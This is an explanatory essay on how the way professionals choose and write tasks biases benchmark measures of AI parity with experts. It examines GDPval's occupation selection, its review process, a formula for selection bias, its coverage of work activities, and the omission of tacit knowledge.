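# How the choice of task authors biases measured AI parity with professionals

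## What it means to say that AI matches professionals

Some evaluations of AI systems use tasks from paid work instead of exam questions. An experienced professional writes up a task from their own job. An AI system and a human professional each complete it, and other people in the same occupation compare the results. If the judges rate the AI system's work as highly as the professional's across many tasks, its developer may report that the system matches professionals, or has reached parity with them.

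The best documented evaluation of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 and named after gross domestic product. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) outlines the evaluation, and *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes the full method.

### From brief to verdict

A professional, called the task author, writes each task from their own work experience. Their brief consists of a request and often reference files. Whoever does the task returns a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a nursing care plan.

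Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 slides on *GDPval* include one of these briefs. The worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, on a team that handles reservations for a secondary membership. That membership lets incoming members stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home. The concierge must write a standard operating procedure, formatted as a branded PDF, so that the team enters these reservations accurately and consistently. One attached document lists the steps and another contains the screenshots.

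This task is self-contained, meaning that the brief contains everything the worker needs, without asking colleagues or finding outside records. At a real club, somebody would already have noticed that staff were entering bookings inconsistently, decided that a written procedure was the remedy, and worked out the steps before writing such a brief. Some of that earlier work may rest on tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but cannot readily put into words.

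In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge from the same occupation as the professional reads the brief, looks at the two unlabelled deliverables, and says which is better or calls a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI deliverable. The win-or-tie rate adds the ties, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reports the two rates separately. Parity means that judges rate the AI deliverables as highly as the professionals', and charts usually mark it with a line at 50%. A judge can also score a deliverable against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

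### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, it used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to find high-earning occupations whose work is mainly digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, pharmacists and concierges.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the headline scores come from this gold subset. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

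The task author chooses the task, decides what goes into the brief, and also makes the human deliverable that the AI systems compete against. For the launch results, each AI system produced three deliverables per brief and three judges graded each one, giving nine comparisons per brief and 1,980 per system.

Judges took more than an hour on average to make each comparison, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, an AI system that predicts which deliverable an expert would prefer. The grader agreed with human judges 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between human judges. OpenAI does not treat the grader as a substitute for experts, and the grader's scores are a different measurement from human scores.

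### The scores since September 2025

The best system at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, fell just short of the 50% line. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) presented GPT-5.2 Thinking as the company's first model to perform at or above the level of human experts. Slides by Patwardhan and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 put several models above the line and the top one at roughly 74%, about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) each reported a further rise.

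| Announced | AI system | Win-or-tie rate | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Human experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | Human experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | Human experts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not stated |

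OpenAI attributes the GPT-5.2 result to "expert human judges" but does not say the same of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether the last four rows rest on human judgement. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2, and some of the 12-point rise between them may come from the extra computation.

Ties also make these percentages look further above parity than they are. A system exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so any ties would lift its win-or-tie rate above 50%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, won 49.8% of OpenAI's comparisons outright, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. With that many ties, a system equal to the professionals would have a win-or-tie rate a little over 60%. OpenAI also reports a version with no ties, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 61.0%. That figure is fairer to compare with 50%, and it is still comfortably higher.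 For GPT-5.5, the announcement gives only the combined rate, but the model lost just 15.1% of comparisons, so it would be ahead of the professionals unless about 70% or more of all comparisons were ties.

OpenAI's next two flagship announcements contain no win-or-tie rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, reports Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2 of 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GDPval-AA is a separate scoring by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Elo ratings rank AI systems by their results against one another, so they show which system is ahead but have no 50% line to mark parity with professionals. Ratings also can't be compared between versions. Claude Opus 4.8 stood at 1,890 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in June and at 1,600.1 in OpenAI's July figures for version 2.

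GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. OpenAI described it as the likely onset of artificial general intelligence, which it defines, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a broader claim than parity on a set of written tasks. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes no GDPval score and instead uses other tests of professional work. One of these is Agents' Last Exam, which covers long-running workflows across 55 fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on the same test, which OpenAI cited in November along with Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments.

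Among the announcements from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5's 84.9% is the last figure on the same scale as the original 47.6%. Later systems would presumably score higher.

### Task selection bias

OpenAI has been fairly consistent about what the percentage refers to. In announcing GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it described GDPval as a test of "well-specified" knowledge work, and when it launched GDPval it acknowledged that a job usually involves more than the tasks "that can be written down". But the qualifier is easy to leave out. The Next Web (2026), covering GPT-5.4, wrote of "knowledge work tasks across 44 occupations", which a reader could understandably take to mean that the 83% describes the occupations as a whole. Whether the figure is close to right for the occupations depends on how the tasks that authors wrote for the test compare with the rest of the work.

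Task selection bias is the gap between the score on the written tasks and the score on all the work they stand for. It has an exact form. Take all the work in an occupation over a year and cut it into pieces of equal weight, say an hour each. For piece i, let sᵢ be the probability that it ends up as a task in the test, and let wᵢ be the AI system's win rate on it. (The win-or-tie rate would do as well, provided one uses it throughout.) The true average is the mean of wᵢ over every piece. The test averages only over the pieces that became tasks, so each wᵢ counts in proportion to sᵢ:

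measured score = mean(s × w) / mean(s)

The covariance of s and w, written Cov(s, w), is mean(s × w) − mean(s) × mean(w). It is positive when the pieces that authors are more likely to write up are also the ones on which the AI system does better. Subtracting the true average, mean(w), from the measured score gives:

measured score − true average = Cov(s, w) / mean(s)

This holds for the score one would expect over many tasks. With only a few tasks, chance adds noise on top.

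The choice of tasks biases the score only if task authors favour some kinds of work and the AI system does better or worse on those kinds than on the rest. If every piece of work has the same chance of becoming a task, the test is a fair sample, however small. Even if authors heavily favour some kinds of work, the score is unbiased as long as the AI system does equally well on the rest. To show that a test overstates parity, a critic must therefore show both that it omits some work, such as work that depends on tacit knowledge, and that AI systems do worse on that work.

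If authors write twice as many tasks of every kind, the covariance and mean(s) both double, so dividing one by the other gives the same bias. A larger test therefore reduces noise but doesn't correct the bias from how authors select tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 40% of a job is easily specified work, on which an AI system has a win rate of 0.7, and the other 60% is context-heavy work, on which its win rate is 0.3. Its true average win rate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, somewhat below parity. Now suppose that task authors write up 27% of the easily specified pieces and 2% of the context-heavy ones. Easily specified work then makes up 90% of the written tasks, and the measured win rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The formula gives the same gap, since Cov(s, w) / mean(s) = 0.024 / 0.12 = 0.20. The choice of tasks alone raises the measured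 win rate from below parity to well above it, even though every individual comparison is fair.

The test instead understates parity if authors favour tasks that models fail. They might do this because such tasks seem more interesting, or because the test's builders use difficulty filtering, keeping or dropping tasks according to whether current AI systems fail them. If only 20% of the written tasks in the same invented job were easily specified, the test result would be 0.38, which is 0.08 too low.

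| What authors favour (invented job) | Easily specified share of written tasks | Measured score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 40% | 0.46 | 0 |
| Easily specified work | 90% | 0.66 | +0.20 |
| Tasks that models fail | 20% | 0.38 | −0.08 |

The bias can also become negative without any change in which tasks authors choose. If the two win rates are swapped, so that the AI system is better at the context-heavy work, the same 90% preference for easily specified tasks gives a score of 0.34 when the true value is 0.54. This case may seem unlikely, but the direction of the bias still needs to be established with evidence, separately for each occupation if necessary.

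That evidence is hard to get. A test yields win rates only for the tasks in it, and nobody records the probability that a given hour of work becomes a task. Patwardhan and colleagues did ask experts to rate how representative each task was of their occupation, and the gold subset averaged 4.5 out of 5. But a high rating means that a task resembles real work, which it can do without making up much of the job. The concierge's booking procedure could be rated 5 out of 5 even if concierges spent only two days a year writing procedures.

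The formula also treats wᵢ as fixed, but writing a brief can change it. An author who includes background that a colleague would otherwise have had to find makes the task easier for anyone who lacks that background, including an AI system. The score can then be too high even if authors sample the work evenly, because the task in the test is not quite the same as the one in the job.

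## Which occupations and activities get any tasks at all

The designers of a test decide which occupations will have task authors before any tasks are written. Work outside those occupations has sᵢ = 0 in the formula for task selection bias, so it can't become a task, however common or valuable it is. The same is true of any work inside a chosen occupation that the rules exclude. How much this matters depends on what people think the score describes.

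### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

The nine sectors that passed GDPval's 5% threshold together make up about 76% of US GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. Within each sector they took the five occupations with the largest total wages, provided that the work was "predominantly digital". Retail trade supplied only four, so GDPval covers 44 occupations rather than 45.

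| Sector | Share of GDP | Largest chosen occupation, by total wages | Smallest chosen occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | Property managers, $24.5bn | Concierges, $1.8bn |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, $33.8bn | Recreation workers, $11.5bn |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Production supervisors, $51.1bn | Mechanical engineers, $31.6bn |
| Professional services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239.2bn | Project management specialists, $108.8bn |
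| Health care | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323.1bn | Medical secretaries, $37.9bn |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers, $147.7bn | Financial analysts, $39.7bn |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers, $477.2bn | Private detectives, $2.4bn |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Sales representatives (non-technical), $103.2bn | Order clerks, $3.9bn |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors, $16.6bn | Film and video editors, $2.4bn |

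Some of the results are odd. The list has no teachers, and general managers, who work in every industry, count as retail trade, as do private detectives. An occupation's rank within its sector also matters more than its size. A professional services occupation with total wages of $108 billion would have missed the list, while concierges got in with $1.8 billion.

Each of the 44 occupations then gets five briefs in the gold subset, so concierges count as much toward the headline score as general managers, whose total wages are 265 times as large. General managers, registered nurses and software developers earn over a third of the $3 trillion paid to the 44 occupations but supply only 15 of the 220 briefs. The ten occupations in real estate and information earn about 3% of that total and supply 50. Weighting occupations by wages or hours could therefore change the headline score, even if every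 brief were typical of its occupation.

### What counts as digital

O*NET describes each occupation as a list of one-sentence tasks. An O*NET task is an ongoing duty, such as explaining rental fees to customers, whereas a GDPval task is a single assignment with its own brief.

To decide which occupations were digital, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each O*NET task along with the occupation and sector. They asked it to answer 0 if the task was "primarily manual/physical" and 1 if it was "primarily digital/knowledge work". They then weighted the answers by O*NET's survey ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is:

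weight of a task = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

digital score = total weight of the tasks marked 1 / total weight of all tasks

An occupation qualified if its digital score was at least 60%.

Counter and rental clerks, for example, qualified because GPT-4o labeled ten of their 16 O*NET tasks as digital, and those ten carry 63.9% of the weight. If any one of the ten had been labeled manual, the score would have fallen below the 60% cutoff. Some of the labels look arbitrary. Advising customers on the use and care of merchandise counted as digital, while greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent counted as manual.

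The ratings make little difference here, since ten tasks out of 16 is 62.5% without any weighting. One reason is that the formula compresses differences in frequency. Suppose a worker does one task every hour and another once a year, and both have an importance of 4 and a relevance of 80. Their weights are 0.87 and 0.58, so the yearly task counts for two-thirds as much as the hourly one. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency ratings are categories rather than measured amounts, and use them as a rough guide to how central a task is. A 60% digital score therefore means roughly three-fifths of the duties on O*NET's list, not three-fifths of working time.

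The "digital" label also covers more than digital work, because the prompt groups it with knowledge work of any kind. Lawyers have a digital score of 1.000, although their O*NET tasks include presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants. Registered nurses score 0.81. A high score shows that GPT-4o considered most of the job to be knowledge work, but a lot of knowledge work produces no file that a grader could compare with another.

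Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital scores against a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which rates occupations on cognitive and manual content. As expected, more digital occupations scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. But one of the two non-routine cognitive measures is interpersonal work, so the filter tends to select occupations in which dealing with people matters a lot, even though the test excludes tasks involving communication between individuals.

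The wording of the filter question also affects which occupations are included. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes another filter, in which GPT-4o was asked whether an occupation primarily involves computer use. The filter dropped some nursing and education occupations that the researchers thought belonged in their study, so they exempted a list of 427 occupations from it. A single sentence also gives any model limited information about a task. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that a task may read as suitable for AI but in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for serious outcomes.

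### One O*NET task in seven, but most work activities

The 44 occupations have 1,470 O*NET tasks between them. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the gold subset touches 208 of these tasks (14.15%) and 26 of O*NET's 41 work activities (63.4%). They write in their abstract that GDPval covers "the majority" of work activities.

Both figures can be true because they count different things. O*NET tasks are specific, and most belong to a single occupation, so a brief for one occupation usually doesn't cover another's tasks. Each occupation has about 33 tasks and only five briefs, so each brief would have to cover six or seven different tasks to include them all. Work activities are broad headings, such as "Getting Information", that apply across the whole economy, so one brief in one occupation is enough to cover a heading for the entire test.

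The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that the full set covers most work activities "for each occupation". The 63.4% figure can't support this because it pools all 44 occupations and describes only the gold subset. The full set presumably covers many more O*NET tasks, but the headline scores don't come from it.

Neither percentage measures a share of working time. The O*NET tasks without a brief could be rare duties or ones that fill most of the day, and an O*NET task counts as covered if a single brief involves even part of it. Still, with about five O*NET tasks covered per occupation, it is hard to treat an occupation's results as a measure of performance on the whole job.

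Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* using one of the published briefs, in which a federal grants manager must create a tool for assessing how risky each applicant is. They classify the task as mainly inspection and design, two of 18 types of work activity that they derived from O*NET, and conclude that it isn't evidence about grant administration as a whole. They recommend that test designers report which activities each task represents, because an occupation's name covers too many different kinds of work.

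Adding tasks doesn't necessarily cover more of an occupation's work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists based on 114 test items, far more than GDPval has for any occupation. Those items cover two of the ten intermediate work activities that O*NET links to economists.

OpenAI's description of GDPval has become narrower. In the abstract of the October 2025 version, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that the test evaluates "real-world economically valuable tasks". In the conference version, they wrote "digital knowledge-work tasks", although the title still refers to economically valuable tasks in general. Under the narrower description, leaving out physical work no longer biases the score, because the score isn't meant to represent that work. But the test still omits digital work in the occupations OpenAI didn't choose, as well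 as the digital O*NET tasks for which nobody wrote a brief.

### How other tests spread their tasks

GDPval still covers a wider range of work than most tests of AI. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the US labour market with 43 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to rank AI systems. Each benchmark is at least partly related to work and requires an AI system to act step by step in an environment such as a web browser.

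The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues sampled the large, repetitive benchmarks in small batches until further batches added little coverage, which reduced the total to 10,288. GPT-5 then matched each task to O*NET's job families and work activities. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the matches.

The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, mostly in programming. Wang and colleagues calculate that this field accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management and legal work made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples, although they estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70% digital, so a lack of digital work in other fields doesn't explain the imbalance. Many tasks involved getting information or working with computers, while few involved interacting with other people.

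Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where it is easy to specify a task and check the answer. If they are right, the preference for work that is easily put in writing starts with the choice of field, before a professional writes a brief. This is plausible, but the mapping shows only where the tasks are, not why designers put them there. Commercial demand for coding tools could produce much the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also note that better software skills can speed up work in other fields, which would be a reasonable motive for concentrating on them.

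GDPval covered 24 of the 41 work activities (58.5%), the most of any of the 43 benchmarks compared, and tied for the widest spread of job families, at 47.8%. OpenAI's own count of activities was close, at 26.

But such counts depend heavily on who matches tasks to activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 452 public benchmarks together covered only 24 of 41 work activities, and described the other 17 as physical and managerial. One of those benchmarks, GDPval-AA, uses the same 220 published tasks that OpenAI counted as covering 26 activities. A collection can't cover fewer activities than one of its members, so the two counts must use different standards. Wang and colleagues put the combined coverage of just 43 benchmarks at 85.4%.

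Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) uses a stricter count. Mercor had an AI judge match the tasks in 29 benchmarks to O*NET tasks, and counted an O*NET task as covered only if at least five benchmark tasks matched it. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks, or about 5%. These fall within 208 of 923 occupations, and an occupation counts as covered even if only one of its O*NET tasks qualifies. (By coincidence, GDPval touches 208 O*NET tasks.) Mercor combined the result with AI-generated estimates of how workers divide their time, and concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

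Coverage varies widely between job families. Tasks exist for 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but for only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. Six of the 22 job families have none. O*NET tasks are more likely to be covered if the occupation has a large total wage bill. In Mercor's example, lawyers' AI-exposed tasks are heavily covered, while the similarly exposed tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks are barely covered. GDPval's rule also favours occupations with large wage bills, though taking five from each sector brings in some smaller, middle-income ones such as order clerks.

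Mercor's map covers five of seven legal occupations, while legal work seems almost absent from Wang and colleagues' results. The two studies measure coverage differently. Wang and colleagues report legal work's share of all examples, which the many programming tasks push down. Mercor counts the legal occupations with at least one covered task, and it also limited the number of benchmarks from each job family.

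Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because evidence that most work is untested helps it license tasks. It connects professionals in hundreds of fields with AI laboratories, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for licensing, built by the same network of experts. Mercor acknowledges that the results are provisional and that any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage by an amount that is hard to bound. It also left out benchmarks that leading AI systems have already mastered, so some of the work counted as untested may be work that AI does well. The 90% figure is best read as a rough upper estimate of how much work goes untested.

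A test can also cover many occupations but only a narrow range of work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects with mostly visual results, and APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. GDPval has by far the most occupations, at 44, but Brand and Burnham describe its tasks as "mostly research and writing". If so, its tasks are much less varied than the number of occupations suggests, because an AI system good at researching and writing documents would do well in many of those occupations.

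### Whether to sample by share of GDP

In the conference version of OpenAI's paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say their budget couldn't cover every industry or occupation, so they began with the largest and plan to add more. Judging one AI system takes 45 comparisons per occupation, each lasting over an hour. At OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour, that costs at least $1,800 per occupation, before paying anyone to write the briefs.

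This explains why there are 44 occupations instead of 400, but not why OpenAI chose these 44. For a similar cost, it could have drawn 44 at random from all the occupations that passed the digital test, giving larger ones a better chance. The score, suitably weighted, would then have been an estimate for all digital occupations, with a margin of error. Choosing the largest occupations in each sector lets the benchmark cover more of the economy directly, but the score provides no statistical basis for conclusions about the digital occupations that OpenAI left out.

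Some critics think OpenAI was wrong to aim for a cross-section of the economy. In *GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where advanced AI earns a high return, so they call it a mistake to build a general-purpose test around shares of GDP or O*NET's list of occupations. Their own test covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate supply 50 of the 220 briefs in GDPval's gold subset.

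This approach is sensible for someone who wants to know which AI system is the most capable, or where AI companies will make money. A concierge task probably reveals little about the limits of the best systems. But Kan and colleagues aren't asking whether AI matches professionals, and a test with no tasks from social workers or property managers can't show whether AI matches them. Choosing fields for the returns that AI can earn there also risks linking the choice of tasks to how well AI performs. That could bias the score as a measure of professional work in general, though not as a measure of work in those 11 fields.

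## How experts turn their work into test tasks, and what gets left out

After choosing the 44 occupations, OpenAI recruited people in each one to write the briefs. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the steps from recruitment to final approval, and each step makes some kinds of work more likely than others to reach the test. Together, the steps determine the probability that a given piece of work becomes a task, which is sᵢ in the formula for task selection bias.

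The federal grants brief from the previous section is a useful example of this process because *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes the brief in detail. The task is to create a risk assessment tool that works for every type of applicant. The brief names the federal regulations that apply, the Uniform Guidance, but has no documents attached. Patwardhan and colleagues don't give the history of individual briefs, so we don't know what this brief's author considered and rejected, but all 1,320 tasks went through the same procedure.

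### Who writes the tasks

OpenAI advertised for experts on platforms such as LinkedIn and approached others directly. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, fluent English, and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and rejected the rest for lack of experience. Most of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Their former employers included Goldman Sachs, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and the US Department of Justice.

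These requirements make sense if the aim is to hold AI systems to a high human standard, but they also mean that the task authors' jobs may differ from the usual job in their occupation. A concierge or order clerk with management responsibilities probably spends more time writing procedures and reports than colleagues without them. In the golf club brief, for example, the concierge writes instructions for the rest of the team. Designing a risk assessment tool for other reviewers also sounds like a senior person's job. Two briefs are weak evidence, but anyone could test the idea by counting how many of the 220 published briefs require documents that organize other people's work.

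Each occupation had at least five qualified experts. With only five, each would write six of the occupation's 30 tasks on average, so one person's specialty or former employer could strongly influence which work represents the occupation in the test. This influence is partly a matter of chance and wouldn't push the score in any particular direction.

OpenAI paid task authors by the hour and occasionally offered bonuses for producing more, subject to quality checks. Their pay didn't depend on how well AI systems performed, so they had no financial reason to write tasks that were especially easy or hard for AI. But they had some reason to choose work that was quick to write up, such as an assignment with a clear request and files they still had.

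### Choosing tasks from memory

The experts first joined live training calls in which OpenAI presented example tasks, common errors and the quality it expected. Each expert then wrote a practice task, and an experienced reviewer gave feedback until it met the standard. The expert could write tasks for the test only after the reviewer had approved the practice task.

This kind of training makes briefs more consistent. It also teaches authors what a GDPval task looks like, and an author who has just studied several good examples will naturally search their career for similar assignments, with a request, perhaps some files, and a finished document at the end. The grants tool fits this pattern, but spending a month persuading a small charity to fix its accounts before an audit doesn't, although it may be just as much a part of managing grants.

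Every GDPval task started from an actual work product. This helps make the tasks realistic but favors work that leaves a file behind. A manager who advises an applicant over the phone, or decides after some thought that a new form isn't needed, may have done an hour of skilled work with nothing to show a judge.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't mention any rule for deciding which pieces of past work to use. The first version of their paper says that experts "classified their requests against O\*NET occupational tasks", and the conference version says that tasks came from the experts' professional experience and were "then mapped" to O\*NET. In both accounts, the experts remember a piece of work before it gets an O\*NET label. The tasks were not drawn from a random sample of the experts' working time.

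OpenAI could have sampled work at random, though this would have been expensive. It could have contacted professionals at random moments over several months, asked what they were doing, and tried to turn each answer into a task. Every hour of work would then have had roughly the same chance of being selected. Many answers would have made awkward tasks or none at all, but counting those failures would have given an estimate of how much of the job this kind of test can't cover. When authors choose from memory, an hour of work gets into the test only if it comes to mind and looks suitable, and nobody counts the hours left out.

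Labeling the briefs by O\*NET task afterwards can reveal some imbalances, such as half of an occupation's briefs falling under the same task. But one O\*NET task can include both work that is easy to put in writing and work that isn't. "Explaining rental fees to customers" could mean writing a printed guide to the fees or arguing with an angry customer at the counter. A brief that asked only for the printed guide would count as covering both.

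### Rules about what a task may contain

Patwardhan and colleagues say they excluded physical work and any task that involves "extensive tacit knowledge", personal data about identifiable people, proprietary software or "communication between individuals". For a grants manager, this could rule out work that uses the agency's grants software or the personal details in application files, as well as every conversation with an applicant. That is a large part of the job, even though all of it might be done at a desk.

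OpenAI told task authors not to submit personal, confidential or proprietary material, and when reviewers found some, the authors replaced it with realistic fictional data. A nurse could therefore still write a task about a patient by inventing the patient. But an invented record contains only the problems its author thought to include. Real files also have duplicate entries, outdated notes and contradictions nobody has noticed yet. If AI systems are worse than professionals at catching unexpected problems, cleaner files will make them look better, but this is a guess.

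The rule on tacit knowledge is harder to apply, because people often use such knowledge without noticing, whereas an author knows whether a task involved a phone call or a proprietary program. Authors also have to decide for themselves how much tacit knowledge counts as "extensive". They probably avoid work they know is hard to explain but still submit work that relies on knowledge they take for granted.

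OpenAI's models then screened each submission. They checked that the task belonged to the occupation and that people would do it mainly on a computer, and they flagged tasks with missing files or tasks that seemed too simple, such as five minutes of work. Authors could overrule these suggestions. (The grants brief has no reference files, so a missing attachment evidently didn't disqualify a task.)

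Screening out simple tasks removes the quick answers, corrections and approvals that take up much of an office day. In the gold subset, the median task takes five hours, and three-quarters of the tasks take more than two hours and 20 minutes.

This filter may well have lowered the AI systems' scores. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks that take professionals less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. If that trend extends to five-minute tasks, including them would have brought the AI systems closer to parity or further past it. It might not, since some tasks take five minutes only because the worker already knows the people and history involved, and someone without that background would take much longer.

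### Whether a stranger could do the task

Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it followed the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation assessed how representative it was, and a third reviewer worked with the author until the task met OpenAI's standards.

The reviewer from the occupation also had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task "with the provided context". This check probably does more than any other to make the test differ from the job. A good grants manager who moves to a new agency can't do the whole job right away, because they first have to learn who approves what, which applicants have caused trouble before, and what the auditors objected to last year. A task that depends on such knowledge fails the check unless the author explains it in the brief.

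When a task fails because its brief lacks background, the author can add the background, change the task so that nobody needs it, or drop the task. Dropping it lowers sᵢ, the share of the test made up of work that depends on context. Adding the background keeps the task but makes it easier, which can raise wᵢ, the AI system's win rate on it. Both choices probably raise the score. OpenAI has released the finished briefs but not the drafts, so readers can't tell how often authors did each.

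OpenAI had a good reason for the check. The task author also makes the human deliverable and remembers the original situation. If the brief left out a fact that had shaped the original work, the author could still use it, but the AI system couldn't know it. The comparison would then partly measure the advantage of having been there. A fair comparison on self-contained tasks seems hard to run without a check like this. The bias it creates comes from making each comparison fair, not from poor reviewing by OpenAI.

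The check mostly removes the need for knowledge of a particular workplace. A brief that passes can still demand the unwritten know-how that people in the occupation share, because the reviewer has years of experience in the same occupation and may fill in gaps without realizing it. This distinction matters a good deal for whether AI systems benefit from the check.

OpenAI drew most of its reviewers from the task authors. At first, its researchers read every task to find people who consistently wrote good ones, and trained those people as reviewers. The best became lead reviewers, who identified and mentored new reviewers. Researchers continued to check samples of the approved tasks.

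This is a reasonable way to keep quality high across 44 occupations. But people became reviewers by being good at writing GDPval tasks, and would presumably encourage other authors to write similar ones. The reviews Patwardhan and colleagues describe also assess one task at a time. A reviewer could reject a task as unrealistic, but had no similar opportunity to object that all 30 tasks for an occupation called for documents and that none involved, for example, deciding which of several problems to deal with first.

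### Why experts leave out what they know

Even with no rules about what to include, authors would leave out some of what they know because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognize a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how.

In 2014 the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers can't write instructions for a task if the people who do it can't state the rules they follow. Computers therefore replaced a lot of routine work, while people kept the tasks that needed judgement and common sense. If computers were still limited in this way, a test that left out tacit knowledge would almost certainly overstate how well AI compares with professionals.

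Autor also discussed a way around the paradox, which is to let a machine learn from examples instead of giving it rules. Developers build today's AI systems this way, and the systems write fluent English although nobody could give them a complete set of rules for it. We can therefore no longer expect AI to lack a skill just because experts can't explain it. It matters more whether the training data contain plenty of examples. Writing a tactful rejection letter takes tacit skill, but there are many such letters to learn from. The reason one county always sends its invoices late is easy to explain, but perhaps only three people know it. AI systems are likely to have more trouble with the invoices than with the letter.

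Critics should therefore worry most about the omission of local knowledge, which the reviewers' check tends to remove, and of expert judgement that leaves few written examples. Such judgement is hard to study because the experts may not know they are using it.

Researchers have used a method called cognitive task analysis to try to measure how much experts leave out. An interviewer takes an expert through a task in detail, asking at each point what they notice and how they decide what to do. The researchers then compare the resulting list of steps with what experts said without this help.

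Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible, then let them add anything they had missed after the procedure. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, but the most thorough of them explained how to perform only half of the 26 essential steps and mentioned 43% of the important decisions.

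Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to practice. As people become expert, they stop having to think about each step, which makes them faster but less able to report what they are doing. Two other studies of surgeons found omissions of a similar size. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck.

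| Study | What surgeons were describing | Share they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | How to perform the steps of a colonoscopy | 50–74% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Decisions during a colonoscopy | 57–75% |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) | Actions in a cricothyrotomy | 51% |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | Decisions in a cricothyrotomy | 73% |
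| *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* | Decisions in a surgical procedure | Nearly 70% |

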